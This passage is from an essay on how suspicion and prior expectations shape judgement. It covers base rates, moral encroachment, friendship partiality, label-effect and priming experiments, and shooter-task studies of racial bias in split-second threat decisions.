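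One of Siegel's variations connects this with the likelihood ratio. Jack has left Jill an angry note, so she has good reason to think he is angry, but his face would now look angry to her whether he was scowling or not. Because she would have had the same experience either way, its likelihood ratio is one and it adds no evidence of his anger, however good her original reason was. Nora's case may be less extreme. Suppose 60% of thieves and 20% of innocent guests would look furtive at the coat rack. For a neutral onlooker, a furtive look triples the odds of theft. If suspicion makes half of all relaxed faces look furtive to Nora, she will see furtive looks on 80% of thieves and 60% of innocent guests, so the look should raise her odds by only a third.

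Nora could make that correction only if she knew about her tendency. The dogmatists have a point here, since it seems harsh to call her unreasonable for trusting her eyes when nothing has warned her against it. But a host deciding whether to question the man on Nora's word needs to know how reliable her impression is, and whether she is to blame for it hardly matters. Siegel is right that the cause of the impression is relevant to that decision.

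Suspicion also probably doesn't change what people see. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), the psychologists Firestone and Scholl argued that none of the hundreds of experiments on the subject had given compelling evidence that a belief, desire or mood alters perception itself. In one of those experiments, people who had been thinking about an unethical deed rated the room they were in as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated it with a row of grey patches in place of the numbers. If guilty thoughts darkened people's vision, the patches would have looked darker too, and people would have chosen the same patch as everyone else. They still chose a darker one, so the thoughts must have changed their answers and not their eyesight.

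Another experiment used a Black face and a white face that matched in average brightness. The Black face looked darker, which the original researchers attributed to race. Firestone and Scholl blurred the pictures until most viewers thought both faces were the same race, and those viewers still judged the one made from the Black face darker. Details of light and shade could therefore explain the difference. Firestone and Scholl also suspect that experiments in which people rated the anger in Black or Arab faces measured what people concluded about the faces, which is close to Jill's situation.

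If they are right, Jill sees a neutral face and misjudges it. Her belief still produced the judgement, so the judgement is no better evidence for that belief than a distorted experience would be. Siegel allows for this by pointing out that the problem she raises can be restated without mentioning experiences. But the remedy is different. A second look would mislead Nora again if suspicion distorted her vision. She can correct an error of judgement by looking again, noting where the man's eyes and hands are, and reconsidering.

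### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

As Nora keeps watching, she sees some things that count against her suspicion, and she would be unreasonable to dismiss them for that reason alone. Thomas Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) describes a person who reasons that, since his opinion is true, any evidence against it must be misleading. If two equally reliable experts disagree, he will side with whichever one he consulted first, even if he decided whom to consult first by tossing a coin.

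Kelly points out that people in the experiments on polarisation usually paid more attention to evidence against their views than to evidence for them, and that many of the flaws they found in it were real. In his example, Socrates offers a proof that human beings have immortal souls to Cebes, who is sure they don't. If Cebes rejects the proof only because he disbelieves its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief makes him examine the proof until he finds a word that changes meaning halfway through, he has a good reason to reject it, and that reason would be just as good if a believer in immortality had found it.

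A fact supports a hypothesis less strongly once someone thinks of another plausible explanation for it. When a supporter of the death penalty learns that a state with the penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, he tends to credit the penalty and stop there, while an opponent looks for another cause and may find one. Kelly thinks that an opponent who finds one should give the figures less weight than the supporter, who knows of no other cause. Scientists also work harder on results that their theory can't explain than on results that it can, and this does not seem irrational. In MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?*, Dorst similarly attributes polarisation to people looking for flaws in different places.

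People can reach a biased conclusion without inventing evidence or raising an unfair objection, if they scrutinise only the evidence on one side. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 20% chance that the man is a thief, and then notices four more things. Two, such as a glance over his shoulder, each seem to triple the odds that he is a thief. The other two, such as a wave to the host, each seem to cut those odds to a third. On reflection, all four are weaker evidence than they seem, because he might be looking for his wife, and a thief might wave to appear at ease. Suppose each should multiply or divide the odds by only 1.5. If Nora thinks equally hard about all four, they cancel out and she stays at 20%. If she thinks hard only about the signs of innocence, the signs of guilt multiply the odds by 9, the signs of innocence divide them by only 2.25, and she ends at 50%.

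Kelly's solution is a duty to take account of how one's evidence was gathered. Suppose that everything I know about Leopold comes from someone who passes on only the bad stories. I can reasonably think badly of Leopold until I learn this, but not afterwards. Similarly, people who know that they examine unwelcome evidence harder should be less confident in their long-held opinions. Kelly thinks that people who have never heard of this tendency can be reasonable without making the correction, but he is less sure about them than about the person misled about Leopold, because the bias is their own.

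So Nora can defend each of her objections, but once she knows about the tendency, she can't defend her 50%. She can get back to 20% by examining the glance as carefully as she examined the wave. Kelly treats how long to spend on a piece of evidence as a practical question, which may depend on whether one has a plane to catch. This seems right for Cebes, who risks only being wrong about souls if he skimps. If Nora skimps, someone else may suffer, which gives her a reason Cebes lacks to look for innocent explanations.

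### Charity towards friends

If the man at the coat rack is Nora's friend, the bias probably runs the other way. She looks for an innocent explanation of the glance, takes the wave at face value, and her estimate falls from 20% to about 6% on the same four observations. Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller have argued separately that good friends interpret each other charitably in this way and that friendship can demand it. *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (Kawall, 2013) summarises their view that friends look for kind explanations of each other's conduct that they would not offer for a stranger and that a neutral onlooker would probably not reach.

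In Stroud's example, somebody tells you that your friend Sam slept with someone and then cruelly never returned their calls. According to Stroud, a good friend resists the story or finds a version of it that reflects less badly on Sam. In Keller's example, Eric ought to be open to seeing his friend Rebecca's poetry as she sees it, although this openness gives him no evidence of its quality. Stroud accepts that "friendship requires epistemic irrationality", a line Gardiner quotes in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*. Stroud also considers whether philosophers should instead change their standards of rationality to suit friendship, but doubts that they can. Gardiner points out that one could also conclude that there is something wrong with friendship, though few people would want to.

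Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff reply that Stroud and Keller have mistaken a common effect of friendship for one of its duties. People want to think well of those they care about, and wishes tend to bias beliefs, but it does not follow that a friend ought to hold the biased beliefs. Others defend a milder duty. *Epistemic Partialism and Taking Our Friends Seriously* (2024) proposes that we owe it to our friends to take them seriously, and that this explains much the same cases without requiring bias. Warman (2019) defends a limited form of partiality in *The Epistemology and Ethics of Epistemic Partiality in Friendship*.

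Rohrer (2026), in *The Amical Epistemic Style, or How Friendship Influences Belief Formation*, mentions the habits of requiring more evidence before believing something bad about a friend and of preferring a charitable interpretation of what looks like bad behaviour. At the coat rack, the first habit would leave Nora's estimate at 20% but raise the threshold for concluding that her friend is stealing. The second would change the estimate itself, and her 6% would then mislead anyone who relied on it, including the friend if he had begun to steal and needed someone to notice.

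Much of what looks like loyalty is also just better information. Nora may know that her friend owns a dark coat and often loses his keys. A stranger who had this individuating information should be less suspicious too. Stroud and Keller need a case in which a friend is more charitable than such knowledge supports, and there Arpaly and Brinkerhoff's reply seems to me the main one they have to answer.

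### Moral stakes and group base rates

We may owe a stranger charity, though not out of the loyalty we owe a friend, when our suspicion or assumption rests on the stranger's group. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. As he walked through the club, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. He told her that all the attendants were in uniform and that one of them could perhaps help her. Franklin had been the club's first black member, and nearly all of its attendants were black.

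Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, uses this incident to set out a dilemma. Ignoring base rates is a mistake, as she shows with the example of a pilot who identifies an attacking fighter plane as Cambodian. The pilot is right 80% of the time, but 15% of the fighters in the area are Cambodian and the rest are Vietnamese, so the chance that this one is Cambodian is only 41%. The woman at the club did not neglect the base rate, whatever else she did wrong. Gendler adds that many readers will have relied on a base rate themselves, by guessing that Franklin was black when they read that he wrote *From Slavery to Freedom*.

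Gendler concludes that it seems impossible to be both rational and equitable in a racially unequal society. People can avoid learning true facts about groups and reason badly as a result, or they can learn those facts and acquire associations that they reject and have to keep in check. Many people choose to ignore the facts. In experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, participants accepted that insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods, but many of them, especially liberals, changed their minds when they learned that risk was correlated with race.

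Moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified, is an attempt to escape the dilemma. On this view, a belief that might wrong someone needs more evidence than a harmless one. Rima Basu argues that people should take more care when the facts they rely on are themselves a product of racism, as the make-up of the club's staff was. Sarah Moss stresses that observers have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics. Renée Bolinger points to the harm that builds up when many people make the same mistake, and distinguishes signals that are fair to rely on, such as a uniform, from signals such as race. If any of them is right, the woman did not have enough evidence to believe Franklin was an attendant, and rationality did not require her to insult him.

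Basu also describes a case involving no insult. Spencer, a waiter, reads well-documented figures showing that black diners tip less on average, and correctly predicts that Jamal, a black diner, will leave a below-average tip. Jamal is not sitting in Spencer's area, so the prediction does not affect the service he gets, but Basu thinks that it still wrongs him.

Gardiner replies that the evidence in such cases is usually weaker than it looks. Franklin was eighty, very old for a club attendant. He was not in uniform, and he was probably behaving like a host. Suppose that 95% of the black men at the club were attendants, that no member wore a uniform, and that one attendant in fifty was out of uniform. For a black man without a uniform, the odds that he is an attendant fall from 19:1 to about 0.4:1, a probability of about 28%. The woman therefore made an ordinary mistake about evidence, and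 explaining it requires no special moral standard. In Spencer's case, Gardiner thinks the figures could at most support the belief that Jamal will *probably* tip less. Similarly, someone who knows that 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow, and that one bird has died, can conclude only that the dead bird was probably yellow.

Gardiner's more basic objection is that only evidence and other considerations connected with truth bear on what to believe. If moral stakes counted as well, a teacher could be justified in believing that half the class will do better than average without believing that any particular student will do worse. New evidence for a belief could also make it less justified by bringing race into it. Gardiner concedes that the basic objection will not persuade defenders of moral encroachment, since they deny its central claim, but the teacher example is harder for them to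 explain away.

The disagreement makes little difference in Nora's case. Suppose that one guest in 1,000 is a thief, that the figure is two in 1,000 for the man's group, and that searching a coat doubles the odds that a guest is a thief. The chance that he is a thief is then about 0.4%, against 0.2% for a guest with the lower base rate. On any theory, both figures are far too low to justify believing that he is a thief. Gardiner makes the same point about robbery, which very few people in any group commit. Moral encroachment makes a difference only when the evidence would otherwise be strong enough to justify belief. For example, a consultant might see a woman's name on the staff list of a firm where almost every woman is an administrative assistant. Gardiner would let him assume provisionally that she probably is one too, as long as he drops the assumption at the first sign that she isn't.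 A defender of moral encroachment could tell him to suspend judgement.

Even then, moral stakes can raise the threshold for acting without changing what anyone believes. The consultant can ask the woman what she does before handing her letters to type, and Nora can ask the man whether he has found his coat before calling the host. Asking first would have spared Franklin, but it would not help Jamal, because Spencer never acts on his prediction. Whether Jamal has a complaint depends on whether a belief can wrong someone who never feels its effects.

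## Laboratory experiments that hold the act constant

To test for a label effect, psychologists show everyone the same act but randomly assign people different descriptions of the actor.

Kelley (1950) used an early form of this design in real classes. Before a visiting instructor arrived, some students in each class read a note calling him warm and others read one calling him cold. He then led a twenty-minute discussion with the whole class, and afterwards the students who had expected a warm man rated him more favourably. Kelley also counted how often each student spoke, because a student who expects coldness may keep quiet and so have a less friendly exchange with him. Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, distinguish that process, in which an expectation changes what the other person does, from one in which the observer only interprets, explains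 or remembers the conduct differently. Only the second process can occur when the observer watches a film or reads a description.

### An ambiguous shove

Duncan (1976), in *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence*, had white undergraduates watch two men on a screen. There were 104 students, at the University of California, Irvine, according to study notes on Knowt. The men argued, the argument grew heated, and one shoved the other. The students thought they were watching a live conversation in another room, and they classified the men's behaviour at six points. In fact they saw one of several recordings, which differed in whether each man was Black or white. Keene, in *(Mis)judging Suspicion*, one of several articles in which legal scholars apply the experiment to police stops, gives the share of students who called the shove violent:

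| Man who shoved | Man he shoved | Students who called it violent |
|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 75% |
| Black | Black | 69% |
| White | Black | 17% |
| White | White | 13% |

The victim's race made little difference. When a white man shoved a Black man, 42% of students thought he was playing around or dramatising, compared with 6% when a Black man shoved a white man. Students also tended to attribute a white man's shove to the situation and a Black man's to his character.

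If one observer put the chance of violence at 17% in one case and 75% in the other, on the same evidence, the odds before the shove would have to be about fifteen times as high for the Black man. No plausible base rate for students in a discussion differs by that much, so base rates would not justify such a gap. However, the percentages are shares of viewers, not any one viewer's confidence. If most viewers found the shove borderline, a smaller difference in expectation could have changed many of their judgements.

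Even so, the gap is very large. If impressions of the shove varied along a bell curve, it amounts to about 1.6 standard deviations, a little less than the difference in height between men and women. An effect that large deserves some suspicion when it comes from an average of 26 people per pairing. Duncan also could not change a man's race with a caption, so different men had to act out the same scene. If one of them shoved a little harder, viewers may have been responding to a real difference in the shove.

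Sagar and Schofield (1980), in *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions*, found an effect in the same direction with other materials. They showed 40 Black and 40 white sixth-grade boys, aged about eleven or twelve, various ambiguously aggressive acts, such as one boy bumping into another in a hallway. Both groups rated the acts as meaner and more threatening when the boy responsible was Black. Hostility towards the other race cannot explain this, since the Black boys' ratings showed the same pattern.

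When the same boys judged what the characters were like, they relied mostly on what each character had done, not on his race, although they thought the Black characters were stronger. So an expectation can influence how an observer interprets an act without the observer holding that interpretation against the person, which would be double counting. The white boys were also more likely than the Black boys to see a threat in acts that involved no physical contact, so an act that is ambiguous to one group may be fairly clear to another.

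Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Duncan's experiment in fifty years. FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Studies published in the 1970s*, a list of attempts to repeat earlier findings, has no entry for it, but the list covers only 64 studies and is far from complete. It does include a similar study from 1976, in which John and Sandra Condry showed people a film of a baby startled by a jack-in-the-box and described the baby as a boy to some viewers and a girl to others. Viewers tended to see anger in the "boy" and fear in the "girl". The atlas lists two failed replications of that study and one with mixed results, which is a reason to be cautious about Duncan's figures as well.

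### A patient and a schoolgirl

In 1974 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Robert Abelson showed clinicians a recorded interview with a man who had recently applied for a job. They told half the clinicians that he was a job applicant and the other half that he was a patient. Behaviour therapists, who are trained to focus on observable behaviour, described him as fairly well adjusted in either case. Clinicians with a more traditional, psychoanalytic background described him as significantly more disturbed when they were told he was a patient.

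People in therapy have psychological problems more often than job applicants do, so the traditional clinicians may just have been using that base rate. The experiment does not show whether they gave it too much weight. It also does not prove that behavioural training makes clinicians less susceptible to labels, because the clinicians had chosen their own schools of therapy, and those who chose behaviour therapy may have been less susceptible to begin with.

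Darley and Gross measured how much a label affected people's judgements before they saw any behaviour. They asked 70 Princeton undergraduates to estimate the school grade level of a nine-year-old girl called Hannah. Some saw her in a tree-lined park near large suburban houses and read that her father was an attorney and her mother a writer. Others saw her in a bare, fenced school yard in a run-down district and read that her parents were a meat packer and a seamstress. Half of each group gave their estimates at that point. The other half first watched a twelve-minute film in which she answered 25 test problems. She got some of the easy problems and some of the hard ones right, and missed the rest. She was sometimes attentive and sometimes distracted.

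If people use a base rate soundly, the gap between the two groups should not grow after such a test. A parent's job is a weak clue to a child's ability. Once observers have evidence from the child herself, they should rely on the clue less, or about as much as before if the test told them nothing. In mathematics the gap grew a great deal:

| | Expected a child from a wealthier home | Expected a child from a poorer home |
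|---|---|---|
| Saw only the background | 4.03 | 3.85 |
| Also saw the test | 4.10 | 3.04 |

The figures are school grades, so the same film widened the gap between the groups from about a fifth of a year to a whole year. Ten students who saw the test but knew nothing of Hannah's background put her at 3.5, between the other two groups' ratings.

The students who had seen the test could all cite evidence for their estimates. Those who expected a capable child thought Hannah had solved 94% of the easy problems and 69% of the moderate ones, while the others thought she had solved 79% and 53%. Their estimates for the hard problems were almost identical. The first group also judged the test to be harder, at a grade level of 4.8 against 3.9, which excused her mistakes, while the second group's view of the test as easier made her successes less impressive. One student wrote that the poorer Hannah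 had "difficulty accepting new information", while another credited the wealthier Hannah with applying what she knew to unfamiliar problems. Both groups said that a child's social background was not very useful for judging ability.

Darley and Gross conclude that people treat a weak label as a hypothesis, hold back from judging until they see some behaviour, and then test the hypothesis in a way that favours it. The students who saw only the background did hold back in one respect, choosing "insufficient information" for 43% of the items on a list of 20 traits and skills, against 22% among those who saw the test. But students rated the wealthier Hannah higher on motivation, sociability and emotional maturity whether or not they had seen the test.

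The evidence that students had no view of Hannah's ability before the test is also weaker than it looks. Darley and Gross's statistics imply that the early gap in mathematics was about a third of a standard deviation. An experiment with fifteen people in each group would miss a real difference of that size more than four times out of five. The early gap was already statistically significant in the ratings for science, social studies and general knowledge. Students may also have formed an opinion of Hannah from her background and been embarrassed to report it. The later gap could then simply reflect an expectation that students had held from the start. Darley and Gross tried to prevent students from hiding their opinions by having them seal their forms in envelopes without names, and all the students said afterwards that they had felt sure of their anonymity.

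The experiment also has a reputation for failing to replicate. In a 2015 *Quillette* article excerpted on Econlib, Claire Lehmann wrote that two attempts at exact replication had failed and had found the opposite pattern, with people relying on the stereotype when they knew nothing else about the child but not when they knew more. Her claim goes back to two studies that Reuben Baron, Linda Albright and Thomas Malloy published together in 1995. FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Studies published in the 1980s* has no entry for Darley and Gross, so a missing entry there is little evidence that nobody has tried to replicate a study.

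The pattern Lehmann describes is what sound use of a base rate would produce. Whether it contradicts Darley and Gross depends on how clearly the child in the newer studies performed, which the word "exact" obscures. If she clearly did well or badly, her parents' jobs should have stopped mattering, and the result would not show how people judge a performance as uneven as Hannah's. A growing gap is the best sign of double counting that this kind of experiment can give, but the evidence for it comes from only 60 students.

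Kunda and Sherman-Williams's experiments also suggest that expectations have less effect when the act is clear. Participants judged the construction worker and the housewife equally aggressive when the description left no doubt about what each had done.

### Hostile words without a hostile actor

In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer reported that an observer could misjudge an ambiguous act without prior beliefs about the actor. Their participants formed sentences from jumbled words, such as "hand break his nose". Then, in what they took to be a separate study, they read about a man called Donald who, among other things, insisted that a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who had formed mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile than people who had formed mostly neutral ones. The gap was about as large for separate acts,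 such as demanding money back from a sales clerk. Psychologists call this influence priming.

McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment at 26 sites with 7,373 participants. They fixed their analysis in advance, consulted Wyer about the procedure, and renamed the man Ronald because readers might have thought of Donald Trump. The main analysis covered the 5,610 people at sites with large enough groups. Hostile sentences raised the rating of Ronald by 0.08 of a point, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.16, and lowered the ratings of the separate acts by the same amount. A study would need 4,362 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect on Ronald.

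The original experiment had 96 participants, four in each of 24 combinations of conditions. Its published statistics may contain an error, because the standard deviations were about six times as large in a similar experiment that Srull and Wyer published a year later. An earlier review of such studies found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations, but the less precise studies tended to report larger effects, so McCarthy and colleagues also suspect that journals favoured positive results.

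Wyer had pointed out that the new participants, unlike the original ones, met the sentences and the story in a single long booklet, often in a classroom, and might have hurried through both. But Srull and Wyer had themselves used a long packet of unrelated tasks in 1980 and still reported the effect. Twenty-nine laboratories ran a second project designed to give priming a better chance. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations in a close replication with 2,123 people and 0.05 in a looser version with 2,579 people, and neither was reliably different from zero.

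These results are strong evidence that stray hostile words do not affect people's judgement of a stranger to any useful degree. They do not show what happens when an observer believes something about the actor. A jumbled sentence about a broken nose has nothing to do with Ronald, so a reader who let it affect the rating would be making a mistake. If the story called Ronald a nightclub bouncer, the reader would have a reason to use that fact, and would still have it in mind while reading about each thing he did. A label can therefore work through ordinary reasoning, good or bad, whereas priming has to work through a faint after-effect of an earlier task.

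The failed replications weaken one explanation of Duncan's result. Duncan thought that seeing a Black man made the concept of violence more accessible to white viewers, so they applied it more readily to the shove. Srull and Wyer relied on a similar mechanism. If two dozen hostile sentences hardly make people judge behaviour as more hostile, it is more likely that Duncan's viewers relied on their beliefs about Black men. Correll, Wittenbrink and Crawford distinguish this kind of interpretation from identifying what one sees, which other researchers study by having people decide in a fraction of a second whether an object is a weapon or a tool.

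### How large label effects usually are

Some psychologists think their field has overstated the importance of experiments like these. Jussim (2015), in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, accepts that expectations bias judgement, occasionally powerfully, but concludes from a review of the literature that the effects are usually "weak, fragile, and fleeting". He thinks that people's impressions of individuals and groups are at least moderately accurate, and often highly accurate, and that teachers expect more of some pupils mainly because those pupils already do better. He accuses researchers of retelling a few dramatic studies while ignoring failed replications and the small average effects in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

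He can point to a comparison of what people rely on when they judge someone. On average, their judgements correlate .71 with individuating information and .25 with the person's category. Squaring these correlations shows that individuating information accounts for about half of the variation in judgements and the category for about 6%. People who know something definite about a person mostly go by it, as Sagar and Schofield's boys did when they judged character.

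Observers have the least to go on when an act is ambiguous. The figure of .71 comes from studies in which the individuating information often pointed clearly one way, whereas an act with a likelihood ratio close to one barely favours either interpretation. A teacher who has taught Hannah for a year has little use for her father's occupation, but an officer who has watched a parked car for ten seconds knows almost nothing about the men in it apart from how they look and where they are.

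A correlation of .25 also has larger practical effects than one might expect from 6% of the variance. With two groups of equal size, it corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation. If 30% of observers would find an act suspicious enough to report when the actor has a harmless label, half a standard deviation more suspicion would raise that to about 50%. Small shifts change the most decisions when many observers are already near the threshold for reporting, as they tend to be when an act is ambiguous.

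Jussim's argument still limits what we can conclude from these experiments. Duncan, and Darley and Gross, deliberately removed the clear information that people normally use. They could therefore show how a label can affect judgement when that information is missing, but not how often people outside a laboratory have to judge without it. A shop guard can usually walk closer or wait another minute, and Jussim gives good reason to think that most guards would then revise a mistaken first impression.

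### Observers who expect hostility from everyone

Some people tend to read hostile intentions into ambiguous acts, whoever performs them. Psychologists call this hostile attribution bias and have studied it mostly in children. A researcher might ask a child to imagine that a ball hits him in the back while other children are playing, and then ask whether somebody threw it at him on purpose. Every child hears the same story about the same unnamed classmate, so any difference in the answers comes from the children themselves.

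In 2002 Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues combined 41 studies with 6,017 participants. Children who saw more hostility in these situations also tended to behave more aggressively, but the link was modest, with an average correlation of about .17. If half of all children were aggressive and half were quick to see hostility, just under 59% of the quick ones would be aggressive, compared with just over 41% of the others. The link was stronger among severely aggressive children and those rejected by their classmates. It was strongest when researchers staged a real incident instead of describing one, so the usual stories may understate how differently children respond to real events.

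Researchers cannot randomly assign children to be suspicious, so the correlation does not show that suspicion causes aggression. Aggressive children may provoke others and learn from the response to expect hostility. A boy whose classmates dislike him may also be right that more of the balls that hit him are thrown on purpose. His expectation then matches the base rate among his classmates, and he is mistaken only if he applies it to strangers who have nothing against him. To judge whether his expectation is accurate, researchers would have to find out how his classmates really treat him, because they cannot learn this from his response to a story about an imaginary classmate.

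## Experiments on split-second threat judgements

Psychologists who study split-second judgements of danger decide in advance which figures are dangerous, so they can count mistakes, which is impossible when a child interprets a story about an imaginary classmate that has no right answer. Their best-known method is the first-person shooter task, a simple video game. Joshua Correll and his colleagues used the case of Amadou Diallo, whom New York police killed in 1999, to introduce the task. Four officers looking for a rape suspect found Diallo in the doorway of his building around midnight and ordered him not to move. When Diallo, who was unarmed, reached into his pocket, they fired 41 shots.

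### The shooter task

*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) describes a game in which the player sees up to four empty scenes, such as a park or a station, each for a second or less. Without warning, a man appears in the last scene, holding either a handgun or a harmless object such as a wallet, phone, camera or drinks can. The player has 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Players gain 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed one. They lose 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

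In the game, half of the Black men and half of the white men have guns, so race gives no clue to what a man is holding. A player who relies on race is therefore making a mistake, whatever the figures are outside the game, whereas participants in most experiments with labels could claim to be using a base rate.

The 40 students in the first experiment were usually right, but their speed depended on race. They shot armed Black men after an average of 544 milliseconds and armed white men after 554. They took 634 milliseconds to spare an unarmed Black man and 623 to spare an unarmed white one. For a second experiment, Correll and colleagues cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds, which forced more mistakes:

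| | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Armed, but the player held fire | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Unarmed, but the player shot | 12.0% | 16.5% |

Players told guns from harmless objects equally well whatever the man's race. They differed in their criterion, which was lower for Black men.

These percentages leave out six pictures that misled unusually many players, including one of an unarmed Black man whom more than 90% of players shot. With all the pictures included, the difference for unarmed men was not statistically significant. The pictures also showed only ten men of each race, so a few who happened to look menacing could have produced some of the gap, much as a harder shove could have in Duncan's experiment. Later versions with 25 men of each race gave similar results, which makes that explanation less likely.

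The players' own prejudice, as measured by questionnaires, did not predict how strongly race affected them. Race tended to affect players more if they thought other Americans saw Black people as violent, with a correlation of .37 among 45 students. In a further experiment, Black and white adults in Denver showed about the same bias. Knowing a stereotype may therefore be enough to produce the bias, although people do not always answer questions about their own prejudice honestly.

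Telling people that a category is uninformative does not seem to be enough to stop them from using it. In *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011) showed 249 students photographs of faces on which an E for enemy or an F for friend flashed for a twentieth of a second or less. The researchers explained that Arab and Western faces were equally likely to be enemies, but students still called the Arab faces enemies more often. Much of the gap came from leniency towards Western faces. Students' readiness to call a calm Western face a friend was about twice as strong as their readiness to call an angry Arab face an enemy.

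The effect of race in the shooter task is usually small. In 2015 the psychologists Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin pooled 42 studies and found differences of a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation in how quickly participants responded and in their threshold for shooting. The gap in Duncan's experiment was roughly ten times as large.

### Police officers and civilians

Most players have been students with no training in when to shoot. For *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues recruited 124 Denver police officers, 127 civilians from the same districts, and 113 officers from 14 states attending a training seminar. The officers were faster and better at telling guns from harmless objects, but the target's race affected their speed as much as it affected the civilians'. In the game, Denver officers shot armed Black men 12 milliseconds faster than armed white men, and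 took 16 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men.

The civilians also had a lower criterion for shooting Black men. The officers from around the country did not, and among the Denver officers the difference was small and just short of significance. Correll and colleagues conclude that police training may leave the hesitation in place but keep it from changing the decision. The evidence for that contrast is modest. The effect of race on the criterion did not differ significantly across the three groups, and a second experiment, with 31 officers, 45 civilians and a shorter time limit, narrowly missed significance. The officers were also volunteers, and some said they would not answer questions about race honestly.

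Practice had a similar effect on 58 students. By their second game of the day, they no longer had a lower criterion for Black men, but the difference in speed remained. When they came back two days later, they had to learn the improvement again. Police recruits in Denver receive about 72 hours of weapons training, so their skills may last longer.

Among the officers from around the country, the target's race affected response speed more for those who worked in larger cities, or in districts with more violent crime or more Black residents. It did not have a greater effect on these officers' criterion for shooting. They may have learned a stereotype from their work, or a local base rate that is partly accurate. Correll told the news service of his university, CU-Boulder, that researchers do not know whether officers are responding to "reality on the ground".

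News reports may also affect decisions to shoot. According to Chicago Booth's *Shoot, or Don't Shoot?*, people who had read about a string of armed robberies by Black men set a lower threshold for shooting Black men, while people who had read about white robbers showed no such bias. This experiment needs a large replication because it resembles the priming experiments that failed at 26 sites, although here the article concerned the same group as the men in the game.

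### Starting lean, rate and amount of evidence

A lower criterion can mean that players expected a gun from the start or that they misread what they saw. Evidence-accumulation models separate these possibilities by using response times as well as mistakes. They treat a decision as a running count of evidence, with "shoot" at one end and "don't shoot" at the other. The count starts between the two, at a point that represents the player's initial leaning. It then moves at an average rate, with a lot of random variation, until the player has enough evidence to press a button.

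For example, suppose that a player takes a series of quick glimpses at a phone. Each glimpse suggests something harmless 60% of the time and a gun 40% of the time. The player presses a button once one kind of glimpse is ahead by three. Changing one part of this process at a time changes how often the player shoots the man with the phone:

| Player | Chance of shooting the man with the phone |
|---|---|
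| No starting lean, 60% of glimpses right, lead of three needed | 23% |
| Starts one step closer to shooting | 39% |
| Only 55% of glimpses right | 35% |
| Needs a lead of five | 12% |

In a simple counting model, a person tallies glimpses that suggest a threat or no threat, and responds when the tally reaches the limit for "shoot" or "don't shoot". Starting the tally one step closer to "shoot" leads to about as many wrongful shots as having poorer glimpses does. However, starting closer makes the wrongful shots quick because the tally has less far to go, while poorer glimpses slow down every response.

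The distinction matters for whether the player is reasoning soundly. If glimpses of a gun are also right 60% of the time, each glimpse multiplies or divides the odds that the man is armed by 1.5. A player who believes that 60% of such men are armed should then, by Bayes' rule, start one step closer to "shoot". That belief may be false, but the player uses it only once. If race instead changes what each glimpse seems to show, the expectation affects every piece of evidence, as it did for the guards at the screen.

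In *Stereotypic Vision* (2015), Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the answers of 45 Denver civilians. Race had no detectable effect on the starting lean, but it did affect the rate at which evidence accumulated. Evidence accumulated about 22% faster towards "shoot" when an armed man was Black and about 28% slower towards "don't shoot" when an unarmed man was Black, though the second difference was only marginally significant. In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (2017), Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson also found that race affected the rate rather than the starting lean among untrained players.

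Correll and colleagues think that stereotypes make a gun look more like a gun in a Black man's hand. They looked for signs of this by tracking the eyes of 39 students. When students responded to an armed man, their gaze was on average 2.0 degrees away from the gun if he was Black and 1.4 degrees away if he was white, so they shot armed Black men with a less clear view of the gun. The researchers also expected students to look more closely at an unarmed Black man's phone or wallet, because he contradicts the stereotype, but students looked less directly at it than at an unarmed white man's. Students may simply have spent longer looking at Black men's faces.

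In another experiment, players saw each man for only 175 milliseconds and gave a quick answer, then an unhurried one. The racial bias was about as strong in the unhurried answers as in the quick ones. By contrast, when the psychologist Keith Payne and his colleagues used large, clear pictures of guns and tools in 2005, second answers were almost perfect. Players can apparently correct a slip of the finger if they saw the object properly. If they only glimpsed it, they have to rely on that memory, and those who answer "gun" may have seen one or may be guessing.

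The rate at which evidence builds towards a decision may not measure what people see. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) had 102 students play a shooting game twice, once with points that rewarded shooting and once with points that discouraged it. As expected, the reward moved the students' starting lean towards shooting. It changed the rate much more, even though points cannot alter what a phone looks like. A change in the rate therefore shows that something affected how people used the evidence as it came in, but not necessarily that they saw a different object.

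Later work has not always found that race affects the rate at which people accumulate evidence. *Examining Racial Bias in Evidence Accumulation* (Carrillo, 2024) reports two studies in which people identified guns faster than other objects, but race made no significant difference. Police officers may also differ from students. When Johnson and colleagues gave officers no information beforehand, race affected which response they initially leaned towards but not how quickly they accumulated evidence, and the officers showed no racial bias in their decisions to shoot.

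### What the dispatcher said

Officers often hear about a suspect before they see him. Such a report concerns a particular case, unlike an expectation based on race, but it can be wrong. In November 2014 an officer in Cleveland answered a call about a Black male on some swings who was pointing a gun at people. Within seconds of arriving, the officer shot Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old with an airsoft pistol.

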